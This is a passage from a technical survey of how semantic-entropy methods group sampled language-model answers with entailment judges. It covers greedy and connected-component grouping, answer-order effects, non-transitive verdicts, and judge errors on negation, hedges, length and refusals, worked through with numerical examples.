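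The computation needed for a verdict also depends on the judge. The prompt by Tjandra and colleagues has more than 350 words of instructions and examples, and the program sends them again for every verdict. At 90 verdicts, the judge processes over 30,000 words to group ten sentences. The prompt by Yeh and colleagues contains the instructions once, together with all the answers.

### Settings that a paper needs to report

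Another researcher can reproduce the groups only if the paper gives the following settings:

- **Model and version.** Pishehvar and colleagues and Vashurin and colleagues name microsoft/deberta-large-mnli, which identifies one published classifier. "DeBERTa-v3-base", the name Bera and colleagues give, is less precise because it is also the name of the model before NLI training, and several NLI-trained versions exist. For a language model behind a commercial interface, the paper should give the dated version, since the provider may change or withdraw it.
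- **Rule.** The paper should state how it combines the two directions.
- **Threshold.** If the program does not simply take the most probable label, readers need to know the cut-off and whether it applies to each direction or to their average.
- **Prompt.** Readers need the full text with any examples. Tjandra and colleagues describe their prompt as having five examples, but the printed version has six.
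- **Question.** The paper should say whether the judge receives the question, and whether the program removes any instructions from it first. The appendix in which Vashurin and colleagues describe their grouping gives the model and the rule but does not mention the question.
- **Input limit.** This includes the method of truncation and the runs it applies to. The 100-token cap applied to only some of the runs by Vashurin and colleagues, so a long pair could receive different labels in different parts of the same study.
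- **Temperature and unreadable replies.** These apply only to prompted judges. Yeh and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for grouping, while a judge at a higher temperature may give different verdicts on the same pair.

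## Greedy grouping, answer order and non-transitive judgments

An entailment judge compares answers in pairs, but semantic entropy is computed over groups. Kuhn and colleagues form the groups from the judge's verdicts greedily, placing answers one at a time and not moving them afterwards. This saves many comparisons and finds the right groups as long as the verdicts are correct. If the verdicts are inconsistent, the groups can depend on the order in which the model generated the answers, so the same answers can receive different entropies.

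### The greedy procedure

The procedure starts with the first answer in a group of its own. It then handles each later answer as follows:

1. Compare the answer with the first member of the oldest group, asking the judge about both directions.
2. If the judge finds entailment in both, add the answer to that group and go on to the next answer.
3. Otherwise, make the same comparison with the first member of the next group, and so on.
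4. If the answer matches none of the groups, start a new group with it.

Suppose the answers are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "It's Canberra", in that order. "Canberra" starts the first group. "Sydney" doesn't match "Canberra", so it starts a second group. "It's Canberra" matches "Canberra" and joins the first group, so the program never compares it with "Sydney".

The first answer in a group remains its representative however many answers join, so it has more influence than the others. If the judge handles the wording of an early answer badly, every later answer with the same meaning may fail to match it, whereas the same wording in the last answer would affect only that answer.

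### Errors in the printed pseudocode

The steps above follow the paper's text and the comments in its pseudocode. The pseudocode itself differs in two places. The loop over groups does not stop after a match, and when the loop ends, the answer is added as a new group even if the answer has already joined one.

Following these instructions literally would put ten identical answers into ten overlapping groups. Each answer would join every existing group and then start another, so the groups would have 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 member. Their shares of the sample would add to 5.5 instead of 1, so the entropy formula would not apply.

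Kuhn and colleagues clearly did not intend this, because the comment beside the last step describes the answer as semantically distinct. Their results also show that they did not run the literal version, which would produce ten groups for every question with ten answers. On CoQA, they report an average of 1.27 groups for questions the model got right and 1.77 for those it got wrong.

The missing exit in the pseudocode is harder to interpret. A program that keeps comparing after a match might put an answer in two groups, or move it from an earlier group to a later one. The reported averages do not show whether the program that ran stopped after a match, so anyone reproducing the experiments should rely on the released code rather than the pseudocode.

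*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has the same ambiguity. It looks for prompts on which one language model gives unusually uniform answers that other models do not share, and it groups the answers greedily, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. According to the text, the program compares each new representative only with answers that have no group yet, and never changes an assignment. But the pseudocode does not check whether an answer already has a group, so it could reassign the answer to a later group.

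These details make no difference when the verdicts are consistent, because then an answer can match at most one group.

### Why one representative is enough only for transitive verdicts

Groups that together contain every answer exactly once correspond to an equivalence relation, which is reflexive (every answer matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C).

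The strict rule is symmetric because it checks entailment in both directions, but it is not guaranteed to be transitive, because the judge evaluates each pair of answers without reference to its other verdicts.

The greedy procedure compares a new answer with a group's representative and applies the result, match or no match, to the group's other members. This is correct if matching is transitive, because every member matches the representative. Without transitivity, an answer can join a group in which it matches only the representative, or be left out of a group in which it matches every other member.

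Kuhn and colleagues justify comparing each answer with a single member of a group on the grounds that semantic equivalence is transitive. In an appendix, they add that their implementation is not strictly transitive, because the classifier makes some errors and is slightly "soft", sometimes accepting pairs that are not quite equivalent. They conclude that there may be no unique set of groups, and that the result might depend on the order of the comparisons. In practice they saw no noticeable problem, because the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the outputs. They still say future algorithms could handle this better.

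Their impression is plausible for short answers, since an average of 1.27 groups means that at most 27% of the correctly answered CoQA questions had more than one group. But a single group shows only that every answer matched the first one, not that the verdicts were consistent.

Non-transitive verdicts can arise in two ways, and they call for opposite repairs. The judge may miss a true match. Take the hypothetical judge from the discussion of the strict rule, which accepts 81% of true paraphrases. If its errors are independent, then for three answers with the same meaning, the chance that it accepts exactly two of the three pairs is

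3 × 0.81² × 0.19 ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such triples would be non-transitive, although all three answers belong in the same group. Even with a judge that accepts 95% of true paraphrases, 14% of these triples would be non-transitive.

The judge may also accept a match that it should reject. Small differences can add up along a chain, so that each answer is close enough to the next but the first and last clearly disagree. In this case, the three answers do not all belong together. Both cases produce two matches and one rejection, so a grouping procedure that uses only the verdicts cannot determine which one is wrong.

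### Ten answers that form a chain

Suppose the question asks for the length of a river, and the model gives these ten answers:

- A, "about 300 km", four times
- B, "about 320 km", twice
- C, "about 340 km", four times

The judge accepts a difference of 20 km but not 40 km. It therefore matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Identical answers always match.

If an A comes first, it represents the first group. The other A answers and both B answers match it, but the C answers do not and form a second group. The sizes are 6 and 4, and the discrete entropy is

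−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673.

If a C comes first, the B answers join the C answers instead, and the entropy is the same. If a B comes first, all ten answers match it and the entropy is 0. In random order, a B comes first one time in five, because two of the ten answers are B.

The entropy is therefore either 0.673 or 0, with an average of 0.538 over all orders. The greedy procedure never produces three groups here, which would have sizes 4, 2 and 4 and an entropy of 1.055.

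The correct entropy depends on which verdict is wrong. It is 0 if the judge should have matched A with C, 0.673 if it should have rejected one of the two matches, and 1.055 if it should have rejected both.

The effect of answer order on AUROC depends on the scores of the other questions. Suppose the model gets the river question wrong and a second question right, and nine of its ten answers to the second question agree, which gives an entropy of 0.325. The river question scores higher than this in four out of five orders and lower in the rest, even though the model's uncertainty is the same in all of them. This comparison therefore contributes 0.8 to the AUROC on average instead of 1.

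Order matters more when a threshold turns the entropy into a decision. Min and colleagues sample six answers per prompt and flag a model as suspiciously uniform if the entropy is at most 0.3. The smallest entropy above zero for six answers is 0.451, when five agree and one does not, so they flag a prompt only if all six answers share a group. They therefore flagged the same 14 cases with thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 17 with a threshold of 0.5. If only one of the six answers matches all the others, the prompt is flagged only if that answer comes first, which happens in one sixth of the possible orders.

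Letting later groups take answers from earlier groups, as their pseudocode does, has a smaller additional effect. If an A comes first in the river example, any B that arrives after the first C moves to the C group, while a B that arrives earlier stays with the A answers. In 4 out of 15 such orders, one B ends up in each group, so the groups have five members each and the entropy is 0.693 instead of 0.673.

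### Joining everything that a chain connects

One way to remove the dependence on order is to judge every pair of answers before forming any groups. Liao and colleagues do this in their audit of vision-language models. They link two responses if each entails the other, then group all responses that are connected by a chain of links. These groups are called connected components.

If the verdicts are fixed, the components don't depend on the order of the answers. In the river example, the B answers connect the A answers to the C answers, so all ten form one group and the entropy is always 0. This grouping is correct if the judge missed a match between A and C, and wrong if B should not have matched both.

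Suppose seven of ten answers mean Canberra and the hypothetical judge from earlier accepts each true match with probability 0.81. The greedy procedure keeps the seven together only if the later six all match the first, which happens with probability 0.81⁶, or 28%. Connected components keep them together more than 99.9% of the time, because an answer that fails to match one member can still join the group by matching another.

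The cost is that one wrong match can merge two whole groups. The same judge wrongly matched 0.25% of pairs with different meanings. Seven Canberra answers and three Sydney answers form 21 such pairs, so the chance of at least one wrong match is

1 − 0.9975²¹ ≈ 5%.

Liao and colleagues pool 60 responses for each combination of image and prompt. If these were split evenly between two meanings, there would be 900 pairs with different meanings, and the chance of at least one wrong match would rise to 89%. Any such match would merge the two groups. Under the greedy procedure, a wrong match usually misplaces only the answer being compared.

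These figures assume independent errors. Real errors probably depend on particular wordings, so the same few phrases would cause many of them, and the risk would grow more slowly with the number of answers. It would still grow, so connected components are less safe for large pools than for ten answers.

In their audit, such merges would often hide unusual behaviour. Their suspicion score multiplies a model's consistency by its divergence from the other models, so if all the responses form one component, the divergence and the score are both zero. Human annotators confirmed 137 of the 142 flagged cases, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what share of all true cases the method found.

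*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), a study of hallucinations in answers to questions about medical images, also merges chains. It uses union–find, a standard method that starts with every answer separate and joins two groups whenever it finds a link between them, which gives the same result as connected components. The paper adds a contradiction filter to prevent antonyms from merging, and the filter's effect on a chain depends on what it blocks. If it removes only direct links between contradictory answers, it changes nothing in the river example, because A and C have no direct link. If it also blocks any merge that would put contradictory answers in the same group, it keeps A and C apart, but B then joins whichever one the program links it to first, so the grouping again depends on order.

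The risk of long chains also depends on how easily two answers can be linked. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.num_sem_sets*, from the uncertainty-estimation library LM-Polygraph, counts groups as connected components. It links two answers if entailment scores higher than contradiction in both directions, and ignores the neutral label. A pair with probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.97 for neutral in both directions would therefore match, although it would clearly not match under the strict rule. A rule this permissive creates many more links, and each one can merge two groups.

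### Comparing with more than the first member

Other procedures keep the greedy order but compare a new answer with more members of each group. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims language models make about a topic. They collected 70 million claims from 27 models, too many to compare every pair. For each new claim, their program uses sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to find the most similar earlier claims, then tests each of these for mutual entailment with the new claim. The new claim joins the group of the earlier claim with the highest product of the two entailment probabilities.

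An answer can join a group by matching any member, so this procedure can also link answers through a chain of matches. In the river example, suppose that the program compares each answer with all earlier ones and that identical answers match best. If the first three distinct answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A, and C joins the group because it matches B. All ten answers end up in one group. If the order is A, C, B, then A and C start separate groups, and B can join only one of them.

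The procedure therefore finds two groups only if both an A and a C arrive before the first B. This happens in 8 out of 15 random orders. In the other 7, or 47%, the entropy is 0. Comparing with every earlier answer makes the result less stable than comparing with only the first member of each group, which gives an entropy of 0 in only 20% of orders.

Wright and colleagues also split groups of more than 100 members with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions of similar texts. This may separate long chains in a large collection, but ten answers are too few for it to apply.

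A language model rated the groups, after its ratings had been compared with human ones. The groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, which here means that their members share at least one piece of information. The model also judged that 13.8% of the ungrouped claims it checked against a group should have been in that group. Grouping by embeddings alone reduced this figure to 0.4% but lowered cohesion to 3.48, so it produced fewer wrong splits and more wrong merges. Cohesion is a weaker standard than sameness of meaning, since two claims can share one fact and disagree about another.

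Kaur and colleagues compare a new answer with all the members of a group and average the scores. Their method is a version of the distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process, a statistical model in which customers (here, answers) enter one at a time and sit at either an occupied table (an existing group) or a new one. Customers are more likely to sit with others who are similar to them.

The algorithm always chooses the most probable group and never draws one at random, although they call the method probabilistic. Running it twice on the same answers in the same order gives the same groups, but changing the order can change them.

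In the river example, suppose a match scores 0.9 and a rejection 0, and ties go to the older group. If the order starts with B and then four A answers, the next answer, C, matches only one of the five members. Its average score is 0.18, below the threshold of 1/3 for a single group, so C starts a new group. The entropy is 0.673, whereas comparing with the first member alone would give 0. If the order starts A, B, C, then C matches one of the two members and scores 0.45, so it joins their group. If the remaining answers then alternate between A and C before the last B, all ten stay together and the entropy is 0, whereas comparing with the first member alone would give 0.673.

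There are 3,150 distinct orders of the ten answers. The method puts all ten in one group in 856 of these orders (27%), and in nearly all the others it forms groups of six and four. Because the method uses averaging, no single answer decides where the rest go, but the result still depends on which answers come early.

The grouping also depends on the threshold. Kaur and colleagues tried values of α from 0.2 to 0.7 and saw very little variation in performance. Over that range, the score needed to join a single existing group rises from 0.17 to 0.41. With α at 0.2, the C in the first order above would have joined the other answers, because its score of 0.18 is just above 0.17.

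A stricter option is to require an answer to match every member of a group, so A and C could never share one. In the river example, the B answers would always join whichever group is older, so the sizes would be 6 and 4 in every order. Order can still change the group sizes in other chains. If A matches B, B matches C and C matches D, with no other matches, some orders give the pairs AB and CD, while others put B and C together and leave A and D alone.

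The table compares the procedures on the river example, under the assumptions above.

| Procedure | Share of orders with one group | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the first member (Kuhn and colleagues) | 20% | 0.538 |
| Connected components (Liao and colleagues) | 100% | 0 |
| Best match with any member (Wright and colleagues) | 47% | 0.359 |
| Average over members (Kaur and colleagues) | 27% | 0.490 |
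| Match with every member | 0% | 0.673 |
| Identical strings only | 0% | 1.055 |

Only three of these procedures give the same entropy for every answer order, and their three values differ, so stability alone is no reason to prefer a procedure. Grouping by connected components suits a judge that misses many true matches, while requiring a match with every member suits one that accepts too many false matches.

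### Exact matches and embeddings first

Many sampled answers are identical, and a program can group those without a judge. In the river example, this leaves three distinct texts with weights of 4, 2 and 4. The judge still has to compare them, and the chain remains. Grouping identical answers first can make the order matter more. If the program keeps the texts in order of first appearance, B comes first one time in five, as before. If it shuffles them, B comes first one time in three, because its two copies now count as one text.

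*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds several more steps. The program first groups identical answers, then merges pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. A DeBERTa classifier then scores the remaining pairs, and the program merges those that score at least 0.8. Finally, the program rechecks borderline pairs and splits or merges groups if this improves an overall measure of fit.

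The embedding step can make mistakes that the judge cannot prevent. With one common embedding model, Wright and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not. With that model, a threshold of 0.92 would merge the two statements before the classifier compared them. The final step would not separate them, because it reconsiders only pairs with a low contradiction score.

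The measure of fit used in the final step, which Tong and colleagues call energy, assigns a cost to every pair of answers:

- in the same group, 1 − (0.3 × similarity + 0.7 × entailment)
- in different groups, 1 − 0.7 × contradiction

The total is the average penalty for pairs in the same group plus the average penalty for pairs in different groups. The program accepts a change if it lowers the total by more than 0.1.

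This measure favours keeping a chain together. Suppose that in the river example, any two different texts have a similarity of 0.9. Matching pairs have an entailment score of 0.85 and no contradiction, and A and C fully contradict each other. If the average over different groups counts as zero when there is only one group, the totals are:

| Groups | Same-group average | Different-group average | Total |
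|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A with B, C separate | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| All three separate | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The single group has the lowest total even though the answers in 16 of its 45 pairs contradict each other. Each pair split between groups adds at least 0.3 to the total, however clearly the two answers disagree, and a single group has no such pairs. If merging A with B and B with C has already put all three together, the final step will leave them together, and the entropy is 0.

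The method nevertheless improved the detection of wrong answers. Tong and colleagues tested two language models on 500 questions each from SQuAD and TriviaQA, using SQuAD both with and without the supporting passages. Replacing the usual grouping with theirs raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in all six comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.016 on TriviaQA (0.817 to 0.833) to 0.173 on SQuAD with passages (0.533 to 0.706).

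These gains do not show that the groups depend less on answer order. The new method also changes how the program combines the two directions of entailment, and lets embeddings decide some pairs. In a separate comparison, which also used reworded questions, the final step alone added only 0.005 to 0.022. Tong and colleagues say their method stabilises the groups, but their experiments measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A test of stability would shuffle the answers and check whether the groups stay the same.

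### Measuring the effect of order

Kuhn and colleagues concluded from inspecting outputs that order causes no noticeable problem, but they give no count of non-transitive verdicts. Such a count needs a verdict on every pair of answers, which the greedy procedure does not collect. Ten answers require at most 90 verdicts, and the count can then be calculated from them.

Ten answers form 120 triples. A triple is non-transitive if exactly two of its three pairs match. In the river example, these are the triples with one A, one B and one C. There are 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 of them, or 27% of the total.

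The greedy procedure gives the same groups in every order if a question has no such triples, but even one triple means that some orders give different groups. Putting the middle answer of the triple first in the list groups all three together, while putting an outer answer first keeps the two outer answers apart. A high count of such triples does not measure how much the order changes the entropy.

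To measure the effect of answer order, a researcher can shuffle the answers many times and rerun the grouping on the stored verdicts. Doing this for every question would give a range of AUROC values for the same answers and judge. If two uncertainty methods differ by less than that range, answer order could explain the difference.

One can also average the entropy over the shuffles. For the river example, this gives 0.538 every time, with a small sampling error. Averaging removes the effect of which answer came first, but it does not correct the judge's mistakes. The result also does not match the entropy of any possible grouping of those ten answers.

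## Where judges err: wording, negation, hedges and refusals

Shuffling the answers does not correct a verdict that is wrong in every order. Some wrong verdicts come from the wording of an answer, such as its length, its grammar or a single "not". Others involve answers that give a fact only tentatively or decline to give one. Researchers have tested how judges handle length differences using model-generated answers, but most evidence on paraphrase and negation comes from NLI benchmarks, which typically pair a description with a sentence that someone wrote about it. Error rates on those pairs may not carry over to pairs of answers to the same question.

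### Short and long versions of the same answer

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "In a Shakespeare play, Launcelot Gobbo is whose servant?" The answers "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are both right, and "Jessica" is wrong. A literal judge would not infer the play from the short answer, so the strict rule would put the two right answers in separate groups.

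If a model answers "Shylock" five times, "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" three times and "Jessica" twice, the correct groups have sizes 8 and 2 and an entropy of 0.500. If the judge separates the two forms of the Shylock answer, the entropy rises to 1.030. This error also affects calibration, which Lamb and colleagues study alongside the ranking of answers. One of their confidence measures is the share of samples in an answer's group. The error lowers that share from 0.8 to 0.5 for "Shylock", which understates the model's confidence in the right answer.

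*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* sampled 20 answers for each question from NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries, and paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. Across 1,000 such pairs, the mean entailment score over both directions was only 0.291.

This mean limits how many pairs can have matched, although it is not an error rate. A rule that requires a probability above 0.5 in each direction accepts only pairs whose average is above 0.5. If 59% of the pairs had passed, the mean would have been at least 0.295 even with every other pair at zero. The rule would therefore split more than 41% of these pairs.

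The strict rule would cause some of these splits even with a perfect judge. The test treats two answers as equivalent if both are correct, so "1969" and "July 1969" would match if the reference answer accepted both, but the strict rule would separate them. The classifier also missed many entailments from the longer answer to the shorter one, so the lenient rule would probably fail on some pairs too.

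The test also exaggerates the problem by picking the two answers to each question that differ most in length. The prompts in the paper's main experiments deliberately leave answer length open, whereas Farquhar and colleagues ask for one brief sentence, which should produce fewer pairs of very unequal length.

### Full sentences and bare names

A second test in the same paper compares the model's most probable answer, a complete sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris", with the dataset's reference answer, a name such as "Paris". Over 1,000 pairs that a language model had marked as correct matches, the classifier's mean score was 0.265.

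In the example, neither text adds a fact to the other. A judge that reads both as answers to the question should find entailment in each direction, so a low score looks like an error. The paper attributes this to the training data, because classifiers trained on MNLI expect complete, grammatical sentences. But the score also depends on whether the classifier received the question, which the description of the test does not specify. The paper's general description of the method joins the question to each answer, but its formula joins it only to the premise. If the formula is accurate, the hypothesis in one direction is a bare name that asserts nothing, and a low score could be reasonable.

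The similarity between sentence embeddings was also low for these pairs, at 0.362. The difficulty with fragments is therefore not limited to entailment.

One text in each of these pairs comes from a dataset, so the test applies less directly to grouping than to marking, where a program compares a model's response with a reference answer. But models also mix names and sentences when they answer the same question repeatedly. If six answers are sentences naming Paris and four are just "Paris", a judge that cannot match the two forms raises the entropy from 0 to 0.673. Always asking for a complete sentence, or always asking for a bare name, avoids most such mixtures.

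Both tests use only pairs that should match, so they cannot detect wrong merges. A judge that accepted every pair would get a perfect score.

### Clipped wording

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, studied a way of saving money on language models by dropping grammar from prompts or answers. They define levels of compression by the parts of speech that remain:

| Level | What remains | "The capital of France is Paris" |
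|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything except determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs | capital France is Paris |
| 2 | nouns, verbs and numbers | capital France is Paris |
| 3 | nouns and numbers | capital France Paris |

Adeyemi and colleagues checked their judge, nli-deberta-v3-base, on 70 synthetic pairs per level, which they made with this filter and treated as equivalent. The judge failed to find mutual entailment in 2 pairs (2.9%) at the first level, 20 (28.6%) at the second and 35 (50.0%) at the third. With so few pairs, the true failure rate at the first level could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Adeyemi and colleagues rely on the judge only at the first level and call it unreliable at the third.

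The higher rates may overstate the judge's errors, because the filter can delete words that determine the meaning. The second level removes adverbs and adjectives, so "The mushroom is not safe" becomes "mushroom is". Even the first level can reverse a sentence's meaning, because it removes "no" as a determiner and turns "There is no evidence" into "There is evidence". The judge is right to reject a pair made up of such a sentence and its filtered version. Adeyemi and colleagues do not report how many pairs lost such words.

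In the main experiment, eight models answered the same questions twice, once with step-by-step reasoning in full sentences and once in a telegraphic style. For the six models classed as non-reasoning, 51.9% of the telegraphic answers were correct but did not mutually entail the same model's full-sentence answer.

On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.7% correctly in each style, so it chose the right option both times on at least 97.4% of the questions. The judge found mutual entailment between the two answers on only 20.7%. The strict rule would therefore have put two answers with the same correct choice into different groups on at least 76.7% of the questions.

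Many of these labels may be correct, as with the long answers about Paris. A full answer contains reasoning that a telegraphic one leaves out, and nobody can infer the missing steps from the short version. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore describe the result as a divergence in surface text and don't claim that the content differs. The splits are still wrong for someone who wants to know how often the model changes its choice.

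They also tried to rule out length as the cause by cutting the full answer to the length of the telegraphic one. The share of correct answers without mutual entailment rose to 80.4%, so they conclude that length is not the cause. This control is flawed because the prompts ask for the answer on the last line, so cutting text from the end will often remove the answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's share rose from 18.3% to 92.0%, as one would expect if the shortened solutions stopped before the result.

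The experiment asked for two styles, so these pairs differ in style more than most answers to a single prompt would. They are more relevant to methods that pool answers from several models, as Liao and colleagues and Vashurin and colleagues do. If one model writes full explanations and another writes notes, a judge may group their answers by style even when the answers agree.

### Paraphrase on NLI benchmarks

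*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) showed that small changes in wording can change the label an NLI classifier gives. In one of its examples, a sentence about beads of perspiration on a man's brow entails both "Sweat built up upon his face" and "The sweat had built up on his face," so a reliable classifier should give both pairs the same label.

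They tested six classifiers trained on MNLI, including three sizes of DeBERTa, in four steps:

1. Select the premise and hypothesis pairs that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Have a language model, Flan-T5-XL, rephrase the hypothesis.
3. Keep a paraphrase only if the same classifier finds that it and the original hypothesis entail each other, and continue until there are five.
4. Replace the hypothesis with each paraphrase and record whether the label changes.

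Two annotators checked 100 of the paraphrases and judged 99% of them equivalent to the original.

On MNLI, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the label for 12.9% of examples. The average was 23.7% on datasets that the classifiers had not trained on, partly because of ANLI, a dataset of examples collected to be difficult for existing models. The classifiers' accuracy on ANLI was only 27% to 53%, and guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Many of their correct labels there were probably lucky guesses, which a paraphrase could easily change. On SNLI, where accuracy was at least 84%, a paraphrase changed the label for 16.5% of examples.

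A larger classifier helped little. On MNLI, the rate was 13.8% for the base version of DeBERTa and 11.5% for both larger versions. The classifiers were less confident in the cases where the label changed, so an entailment probability close to the threshold suggests that another phrasing might be judged differently.

The examples most relevant to grouping are those the classifier first labelled entailment. On MNLI, 13.4% of them received another label for at least one paraphrase, but only 2.8% received contradiction. The rest changed to neutral. The strict rule would reject a pair after either change, while the lenient rule could still accept it if the other direction remained entailment.

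These figures count an example if any of its five paraphrases changes the label. The rate for a single paraphrase could be as low as 2.7%, if only one of the five changes the label in each affected example, or as high as 13.4%, if all five do.

The results also show that a classifier's judgments can be non-transitive. A classifier may accept a paraphrase as equivalent to the original hypothesis and judge that the premise entails the original, but not that the premise entails the paraphrase. The experiment does not give a rate of non-transitive triples for sampled answers, because it tested only one direction between premise and hypothesis and the texts were not answers to questions.

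### Negation

Someone asks a model ten times whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and it answers "safe" five times and "not safe" five times. The correct grouping has two groups of five, and the entropy is 0.693. If the judge overlooks the "not", all ten answers form one group and the entropy is 0.

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and separate answers that agree. If five answers are "safe" and five are "not dangerous", the entropy should be 0, but a judge that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would split them into two groups and produce 0.693. A judge with both faults would rank the two questions in the wrong order. If the model is wrong about the first mushroom and right about the second, this comparison would contribute 0 to the AUROC instead of 1.

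Repeated answers make a judge's error worse. A classifier gives the same output whenever it receives the same two texts, so if it merges one "not safe" with "safe", it also merges every other "not safe" in the sample. Because these errors are not independent, sampling more answers does not average them out.

Classifiers learn to associate negation with contradiction from their training data. People who wrote contradictions for NLI datasets had to write a sentence that was false given a description, and adding a negation is an easy way to do that. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues reported that words such as "no" were strong signs of a contradiction in SNLI and MNLI. A classifier can therefore do well on the training task by relying partly on such words. In the same year, Naik and colleagues tested classifiers for this by adding "and false is not true" to hypotheses. The phrase doesn't change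 the meaning, but it lowered the classifiers' accuracy.

A judge can also miss a negation because the rest of the text matches. Arakelyan and colleagues cite several studies in which NLI models relied heavily on shared words. The overlap is even greater than usual for entailment judges here, because both halves of the input begin with the question. For example, a judge might compare "Is this mushroom safe to eat? It is safe to eat." with "Is this mushroom safe to eat? It is not safe to eat.", which has the same eleven words plus "not".

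Some failures on negation benchmarks would not change the groups. Geiger, Richardson and Potts found in 2020 that models trained on general NLI datasets failed systematically on examples where negation reverses the direction of entailment. For instance, "contains walnuts" entails "contains nuts", but "contains no nuts" entails "contains no walnuts". A judge that ignored the negation would swap the labels for the second pair, giving entailment from "no walnuts" to "no nuts" and neutral in the other direction. The strict rule would still split the pair and the lenient rule would still merge it, as they would with the correct labels. Only a rule that checks a single direction would give a different result.

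These three studies predate DeBERTa, so their error rates do not apply to the classifiers that most papers on semantic entropy use. Arakelyan and colleagues tested DeBERTa but did not test negation separately. Averaged over their six classifiers, at least one paraphrase changed the label to entailment for 3.7% of the contradictions in MNLI. A wrong merge under the strict rule would need the same mistake in both directions, so it should be rarer. Prompted judges did not learn entailment mainly from these datasets and may be less inclined to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, but classifier benchmarks cannot confirm this.

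Two answers can have similar sentence embeddings even when they differ by a negation or a key fact. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* tested factual changes by having a language model replace the key fact in 1,000 correct answers while keeping the style. One rewritten answer credits *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin. The original and rewritten answers had a mean similarity of 0.91. Representations taken from inside a language model did little better, with a mean similarity of 0.87 on 491 pairs that shared their last four words, such as answers naming Heath Ledger and Jack Nicholson as the actor in a role.

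Merging answers by embedding before the judge runs is therefore risky for answers like "safe" and "not safe". For yes-or-no questions, a simple safeguard is to have the model begin its answer with "yes" or "no" and group the answers by that word.

### Hedges

"It is Paris" entails "It may be Paris", because whatever is true is also possible, but the reverse pair is neutral. The strict rule therefore separates the two answers even if the judge makes no mistake. Six plain answers and four hedged ones then have an entropy of 0.673, although the correct value is 0 if the hedge is irrelevant.

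Different hedges can divide the answers further. "It is probably Paris" entails "It is possibly Paris", but the reverse does not hold. For ten answers, five plain, three with "probably" and two with "possibly", the strict rule gives three groups and an entropy of 1.030, although every answer names the same city.

The lenient rule would merge all of these, since each pair has entailment in one direction and no contradiction. But it would also match "It is either Paris or Lyon" with both "It is Paris" and "It is Lyon". A tentative answer can therefore link two conflicting firm answers, just as "1969" can link "July 1969" and "May 1969".

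There is a good case for treating a hedge as part of a sentence's meaning. A traveller has more reason to check the timetable after reading "The last train may leave at 11" than after reading "The last train leaves at 11". Yeh and colleagues build their method on this effect, representing the confidence a statement conveys as a distribution over the probabilities that different readers would assign to it. The mean gives the typical interpretation, and the concentration shows how closely readers agree.

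Yet they prompt the model to ignore hedges when grouping answers. The two choices are compatible because the groups are used to measure confidence, not to word the final answer. One of their confidence signals compares the number of answers in the largest group with the number outside it. If six plain and four hedged answers name Paris, ignoring the hedges puts the mean confidence at practically 1, while separating the hedged answers would lower it to 0.6. The program then adjusts the confidence and uses it to choose hedges for a rewritten answer. If hedges also affected the groups, the model's original wording would change the confidence estimate used to correct that wording.

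If hedges count as part of an answer's meaning, we also need a way to decide which ones match. Readers differ over how likely "probably" is, so no fixed table of equivalent hedges would suit everyone. Yeh and colleagues compiled a lexicon that gives each hedge a distribution of probabilities, using ratings from language models instead of human readers. A grouping program could compare those distributions, but someone would still have to choose how close two hedges must be to count as a match.

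A more basic objection to counting hedges in the grouping is that entropy measures how much answers vary, not how tentative they are. Ten answers of "It may be Paris" have an entropy of 0 whether or not the hedge counts, because they are all the same. If hedges count, a model that always hedges would look as certain as one that never does, while a model that hedges half the time would look uncertain. It makes more sense to group answers by the fact they state and score their expressed confidence separately, which captures both kinds of uncertainty.

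Some words that look like hedges are part of the fact. If the question is whether a drug can cause seizures, "It may cause seizures" is a complete answer, and it differs in meaning from "It causes seizures in every patient". In "You may take both", "may" gives permission. A prompted judge can be instructed to ignore only expressions of the speaker's doubt. A classifier cannot follow such an instruction, so the program would have to remove the hedges before passing it the answers. Deleting every modal verb, as the first level of compression in Adeyemi and colleagues does, would be too crude because it would also remove those that are part of the fact.

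### Refusals

A refusal such as "I don't know" gives no answer to compare. It neither entails nor contradicts "Paris", so a correct judge keeps the two apart. Deciding whether to group refusals with one another is harder. "I don't know" reports a lack of knowledge, while "I can't help with that" could reflect a rule about what the model may discuss. Neither follows from the other, and the strict rule can put each differently worded refusal in its own group.

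How refusals are handled can change the entropy a lot. Six answers of "Paris" and four refusals give an entropy of 0.673 if the refusals form one group, 1.228 if each refusal forms its own group, and 0 if the refusals are left out. The table shows the entropy for each choice when all the other answers are "Paris".

| Refusals out of ten | One group of refusals | Each refusal alone | Refusals left out |
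|---|---|---|---|
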